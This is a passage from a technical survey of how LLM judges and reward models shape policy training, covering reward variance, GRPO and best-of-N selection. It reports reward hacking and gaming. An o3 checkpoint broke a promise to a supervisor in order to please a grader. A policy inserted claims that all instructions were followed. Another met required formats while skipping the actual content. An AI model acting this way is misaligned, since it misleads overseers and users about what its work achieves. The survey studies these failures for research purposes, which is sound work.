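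For factual questions, Yue and Vance advise developers to score the model's most consistent answers before training and count the rejections by type of question. Developers using checklists could do the same by type of requirement, preferably with a sample that people have checked. The count is only a rough guide to later refusals. For Llama, it predicted which types of question would rank highest in refusals fairly well at the strictest setting (correlation 0.65) but poorly at the lenient one (0.14).

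### Siding with the grader

In the examples so far, the policy learned features that happened to earn rewards. It may also learn to predict what the grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and act on that prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this.

Ordinary behaviour can't reveal it, because a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows the grader act alike whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader favours one style of code and users favour another. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

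$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader favours } f) - R(\text{grader favours the opposite of } f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$. Since the users' preference is always the opposite of the grader's, a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The team repeated the test with the developer's leadership in place of users.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Gaps between users, developers and an invented law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

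The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they had described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

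To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on its tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The researchers also supplied the beliefs about the grader, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover a judge's particular errors on its own. But it does suggest that further training can make a model more likely to act on such beliefs. A policy that had learned that its judge overlooks apologies might then include one because the judge would pass it, even when the instruction forbids it.

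## Whether a more accurate judge gives a better trained model

A developer can rarely afford to train a policy with every candidate judge, so the choice usually rests on benchmark scores. It depends on an inference with two steps:

1. A judge that scores higher on a benchmark is also more accurate on the answers the policy writes during training.
2. Training on more accurate verdicts gives a better policy.

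The second step is well supported when the errors are random. In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, policies generally solved more problems after training when the verdicts contained fewer random errors. But judges also differ in their biases and in how widely they spread their scores, and these differences can make either step fail. Most direct tests of the inference use reward models, not prompted judges.

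### Two challenges from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. The team used every model to pick best-of-N answers and to train a policy with PPO, then measured how well a model's accuracy predicted the quality of the results, as scored by the gold standard. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

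The paper calls this link weak, which understates the first figure, although reward models with nearly the same accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. The experiment's design probably also makes accuracy look more predictive. The reward models differ only in how many randomly flipped labels they learned from, so they have few distinct biases for a policy to exploit. Accuracy may therefore predict policy quality less well for real judges.

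In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

I would not conclude from this that accuracy hurts.

 

Other reward models graded the policies, and they were hardly more accurate than the ones being tested. For factuality, the grader was right 77.8% of the time, and the most accurate reward model used for training was right 77% of the time. The differences for relevance and completeness were just as small. A policy's apparent decline may therefore be the grader's error, so these grades can't establish that a reward model was too accurate. The team also varied accuracy by stopping the reward models' training at different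 points, from 2 steps to several thousand, so the most accurate models were generally also the ones trained longest.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested both steps of the inference. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the gold standard in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models to imitate it, mixing preference pairs of answers sampled from the policy, Pythia 2.8B, with pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Two more rewards in the table are perfectly accurate by construction.

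| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy pairs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward, compressed on half the prompts | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

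Among the five trained models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, which serves as the benchmark here, had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. A developer who chose by benchmark score would have picked the model that was worst at ranking those answers. The first step of the inference, from benchmark accuracy to accuracy on the policy's answers, can therefore fail badly.

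A more accurate judge doesn't always give a better trained model. When Wen, Lou and colleagues tested their reward models on answers from the policy's starting model, accuracy predicted PPO results slightly better (0.65 instead of 0.61) but best-of-N results worse (0.64 instead of 0.75). Their random flips may explain the difference, since such errors affect answers from any writer about equally. Rewriting the test prompts did more harm, and the more prompts the team rewrote, the less well accuracy predicted PPO results.

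### Why a perfectly accurate reward can train slowly

The last column of the table concerns the second step. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward puts the answers, but policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues measure those gaps with reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers to one prompt:

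$$\text{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers the policy samples independently for prompt $x$. If the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly equal rewards, the variance is close to zero, even when the rewards rank them correctly.

A simplified policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer shows why this slows training. The effect of $\theta_y$ on the average reward is

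$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. When every likely answer has nearly the average reward, every push is close to zero.

Low reward variance makes the training gradient small at the start, and the main theorem shows that it also limits how fast the gradient can grow. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound holds whether improvement is measured by the gold reward or by the reward used in training.

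A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and another reward that orders almost every pair of answers wrongly but trains it quickly. The inaccurate reward works because it gives one good answer a high score and all the others low scores, mostly in the wrong order. The proof uses the simplified policy above, whereas a real language model shares its weights across all answers. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train quickly and others slowly, and the theorem doesn't imply that accurate rewards are usually slow.

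### The same order on two scales

Suppose the policy writes each of the four lift notices a quarter of the time, and two judges score them as follows:

| Notice | Wide scale | Compressed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.51 |
| Polished, with an apology | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| Without the hours | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| With two faults | 1/3 | 0.49 |

Both judges rank the notices perfectly, so any accuracy test would give them the same score. But the reward variance is 0.056 on the wide scale and 0.00005 on the compressed one. The first push towards the plain notice is 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.083 with the wide scale and 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 with the compressed one, which is about 33 times weaker.

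If training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the compressed scale also changes the final model. Under the $e^{r/\beta}$ rule from the derivation of DPO, with $\beta = 0.05$, training on the wide scale multiplies the ratio of the plain notice's probability to the polished one's by 786. The compressed scale multiplies it by only 1.22, so the polished notice would remain common however long training ran.

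Multiplying every compressed score by 33 would fix this example, but no single multiplier would fix the compressed reward that Razin and colleagues tested, because they divided the gold rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts and left the others unchanged. They also warn that when a policy learns from a few sampled answers, a larger scale magnifies the sampling noise along with the signal. In preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change their findings.

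In the experiment, the compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner, and some may get worse as they exploit the reward's errors. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts.

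It is less clear how well variance predicts success. Halfway through the first pass over the prompts, its correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 across six rewards, compared with −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the six included the compressed reward, which the team had built to be accurate and slow. In three further set-ups with a smaller policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Averaging variance and accuracy gave a higher correlation than variance alone in all four set-ups, but in one of them it was still only 0.29.

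### What remains of the argument under GRPO

These experiments mostly used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Under GRPO, both scales in the lift example give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the policy learns the same thing from either. GRPO would also undo the compression of the gold reward, because the factor of 1,000 cancels within each group.

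The argument still holds in three other forms, the first of which involves noise. Suppose each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 when it repeats a judgment. This is harmless on the wide scale. On the compressed scale, where the plain notice scores only 0.01 higher than the polished one, the judge would put them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and GRPO would magnify those mistakes to full size. Under GRPO, poor separation therefore becomes an accuracy problem, which a test can detect by repeating judgments on the policy's own answers.

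When a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, GRPO has no gap to magnify. A third theorem by Razin and colleagues uses a reward that favours one excellent answer and scores all others equally. This reward works well for a policy that sometimes writes that answer, but hardly at all for one that almost never does. Judges that pass only answers meeting every requirement have a similar effect. If a policy meets all the requirements 2% of the time, 85% of its groups of eight contain no passing answer, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Which judge is better therefore depends partly on the policy being trained.

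Finally, the relative spacing of scores within a group still matters. A judge that scores the four notices 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 ranks them as well as the other judges do, so no accuracy score would distinguish it from them, but the advantages become +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. Training now makes the polished notice, which previously had an advantage of zero, less likely. This is arguably the better reward for a manager who wants every requirement met.

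Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with four public reward models, sampling two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns any gap in reward into advantages of equal size, so only the order of the answers can matter. Two of the reward models had the same accuracy, 70.0%, on answers from one policy, Pythia 1B, but training with one raised the gold reward by 0.131 and training with the other raised it by 0.067. The less effective one had the higher variance and the higher RewardBench score, so neither measure explains the difference. The two reward models probably made different mistakes, and one set may have been easier for the policy to exploit. On a Llama policy of similar size, all four reward models gave about the same gain.

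### Picking an answer and training a policy

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results much better than they predict training results. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions from an online chat service and had a model write eight answers to each. People checked every answer against a list of requirements. Each of fifteen judges picked the answer it considered best from each set of eight, and the team scored the judge by the share of requirements its picks met.

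They compared these results with the judges' benchmark scores using Somers' D, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Scores on *IF-RewardBench* tracked the best-of-8 results considerably better than scores on older tests did. One reason may be that judges rank several answers to each instruction on this test. Wen, Lou and colleagues had found that adding answers per prompt makes accuracy a better predictor, even with the same annotation budget.

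This is good evidence for choosing a judge by its *IF-RewardBench* score if the aim is best-of-N on similar instructions. But the new instructions went through the same annotation process as the benchmark, and the scoring formula was also the same, which makes the two results more likely to agree. The paper also presents ranking ability as essential for training, but the study didn't train a policy to test this.

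*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including precise instruction following. For most prompts, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. For the first use, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average results on these tests correlated at 0.87 with their *RewardBench 2* scores. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, the only one of the seven devoted to checkable instructions.

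For the second use, the team trained a policy, Tülu 3 8B, with PPO and 17 of the reward models. The policy's average over nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Poor reward models gave worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO had achieved with the same preference data. This comparison may miss some differences, because the team reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak.

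Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model, though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. This seems to conflict with the advice to avoid a judge from the policy's own family because of self-preference. The two may not conflict in practice, since the PPO runs tested trained reward models and the self-preference studies tested prompted judges, but no experiment here compares the two risks directly.

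In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured reward models with 12 metrics in 12 areas, using human preferences and answers that a program can verify. They then used reward models in a full training run and had people on a large crowdsourcing platform compare the resulting policies. With these results, developers can choose metrics by how well they predict which trained policies people prefer, instead of assuming that accuracy is the right metric. Developers rely on benchmarks because such training runs are expensive.

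Selection is easier to predict because it depends on less of the judge's output. Best-of-N keeps the answer with the highest score, regardless of the margin, so both scales in the lift example pick the plain notice. Razin and colleagues prove that a judge with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N. Errors in the order of the lower-ranked answers make no difference to the user if the judge's top choice is right.

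Selection also limits how much harm a judge's error can do. Best-of-8 can make an answer at most eight times as likely. Suppose a policy adds "This notice meets all your requirements" to one answer in a thousand, and the judge always prefers answers that contain it. Best-of-8 would raise the share of answers with that sentence to about 0.8%. Training has no such limit and can raise it to nearly 100%. Training also produces answers unlike those in the benchmark, so the judge's accuracy on them may differ from its benchmark accuracy.

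Best-of-N selection and PPO depend on different parts of the ranking. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that best-of-N results were easiest to predict from a judge's accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers. PPO results were easiest to predict from accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers, presumably because the policy soon stops writing poor answers. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark of obvious failures and still be of little help late in PPO training.

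Better selection may not carry over fully to training, either. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one improved the trained policy, but by much less than it improved best-of-N selection. A compressed reward scale is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team divided rewards by each group's standard deviation. They suggest that the cause could be errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training method.

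### Training for instruction following

The studies above mostly measure general quality, mathematics or knowledge. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge specifically to check requirements, then used it to train a policy. Both models started from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. People marked whether each answer met each requirement and explained why. The judge first learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for agreeing with the human verdicts.

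The judge's F1 score, measured against human judgments, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723). The policy trained with this judge met every requirement on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, up from 51.4%. The largest gain, 9.1 points, was on instructions with a system prompt.

The paper gives no score for a policy trained with the original judge, so the two judges can't be compared that way. It reports only that policies exploited the original judge more easily, and gives an example. In early runs, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The team trained the judge and also added two requirements to every checklist, that answers contain no self-praise or other odd additions and that they not break off. The exploit disappeared, but it came back when the team removed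 the two requirements, so the more accurate judge was not enough to prevent it.

Another model judge, o3-mini, measured the gains, so part of the improvement could reflect traits that model judges in general score highly. The score on IFEval, which is checked by programs, rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, though there was little room left for improvement.

The same judge produced quite different policies depending on how its verdicts were turned into a reward. Training with a reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise produced the 58.1%. Rewarding the share of requirements met reached only 53.6%, so two-thirds of the gain disappeared with no change in the judge's accuracy. The authors suggest that partial credit lets more of the judge's errors into the reward. The benchmark also favours the strict reward, because it counts only answers that meet every requirement. The strict reward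 depends on the policy already being fairly good. Maverick met every requirement on about half of the benchmark's prompts before training, so most groups probably contained both passes and failures.

A second comparison comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which used Qwen2.5-72B to label preference pairs in two ways. Wen and colleagues later tested the same model with and without a checklist. The table lists these results alongside those from studies that measured both a judge and a policy.

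| Judge or reward model | Judge's quality | Policy before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick, trained as a judge (He and colleagues) | F1 of 0.728 | 51.4% → 58.1% |
| Maverick, untrained | F1 of 0.515 | no score reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B with a checklist | Tau of 0.181 | 78.1 → 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | Tau of 0.048 | 78.1 → 76.1 |
| Reward models close to the policy (Malik and colleagues) | 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark | 54.1 → about 60 in each case |

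The two Qwen rows fit the idea that better judging gives a better policy, but the judge tests don't closely match how the training labels were made. In the test without a checklist, the judge compared answers in pairs, whereas the training labels came from averaged scores. Programs also helped produce the checklist labels. Even with a checklist, the judge was poor. Its tau of 0.181 means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 59% of pairs correctly. The policy still gained six points, probably because the method filtered for wide gaps, which made the labels that reached the policy more accurate than the judge was on average.

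In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five small models with GRPO, using programs to check requirements such as a word count or a format. The verdicts of such programs are about as accurate as a judge's can be. The share of IFBench prompts on which the models met the requirements rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the quality of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

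One user asked for definitions of four musical terms, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained policy listed the four terms with the correct marks but defined none of them. The program correctly judged that the list had the required format, but the reward didn't cover whether the terms were defined. Similarly, a judge's accuracy on a checklist can't make up for a requirement missing from that checklist.

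The team tried three ways to protect the request. Each could add a bonus of 0.1 to the reward of an answer that had passed at least one program check. In the first two, a model judge rated the answer's quality, and answers rated above that judge's average got the bonus. One used the policy's own starting model as the judge, and the other used the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The third used no judge and instead measured the answer's probability under the starting policy, given only the request. An answer got the bonus if this probability fell within a range set by two reference answers. Answers above the range got no reward at all, because repetitive text can be highly probable.

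The table shows the share of answers that met every requirement on two tests that the programs had not been written for.

| Reward | Tülu 3 8B: AdvancedIF | Tülu 3 8B: FollowBench | Qwen3 4B: AdvancedIF | Qwen3 4B: FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 65.3% | 41.1% | 67.7% |
| Programs only | 28.4% | 58.9% | 44.6% | 68.9% |
| Programs and self-judging | 30.2% | 60.3% | 44.2% | 70.0% |
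| Programs and the larger judge | 28.9% | 63.3% | 46.9% | 66.1% |
| Programs and the probability range | 32.9% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 70.4% |

Training with the larger judge had no consistent advantage over self-judging. It did better on six of the study's 11 measures for Tülu and eight for Qwen3 4B, but several of the differences are within the variation between repeated evaluations. The method without a judge beat both the larger judge and self-judging on ten measures for Tülu and seven for Qwen3 4B. Training with the larger judge led to the highest quality ratings on IFBench, but those ratings used the same prompt that the judge had used during training.

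Yoon and colleagues did not report how accurate either judge was, so the larger judge may not have been more accurate. The bonus also depends only on whether an answer scored above average, which discards most of what a better judge could add. The judge's influence also varies during training. If four answers earn 0, 0, 1 and 1.1, GRPO gives the last two answers advantages of 0.90 and 1.09, so the bonus hardly matters. If all four pass the program checks and two get the bonus, those two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the judge alone determines which answers are reinforced. Its errors therefore matter most once the policy has learned to pass the checks.
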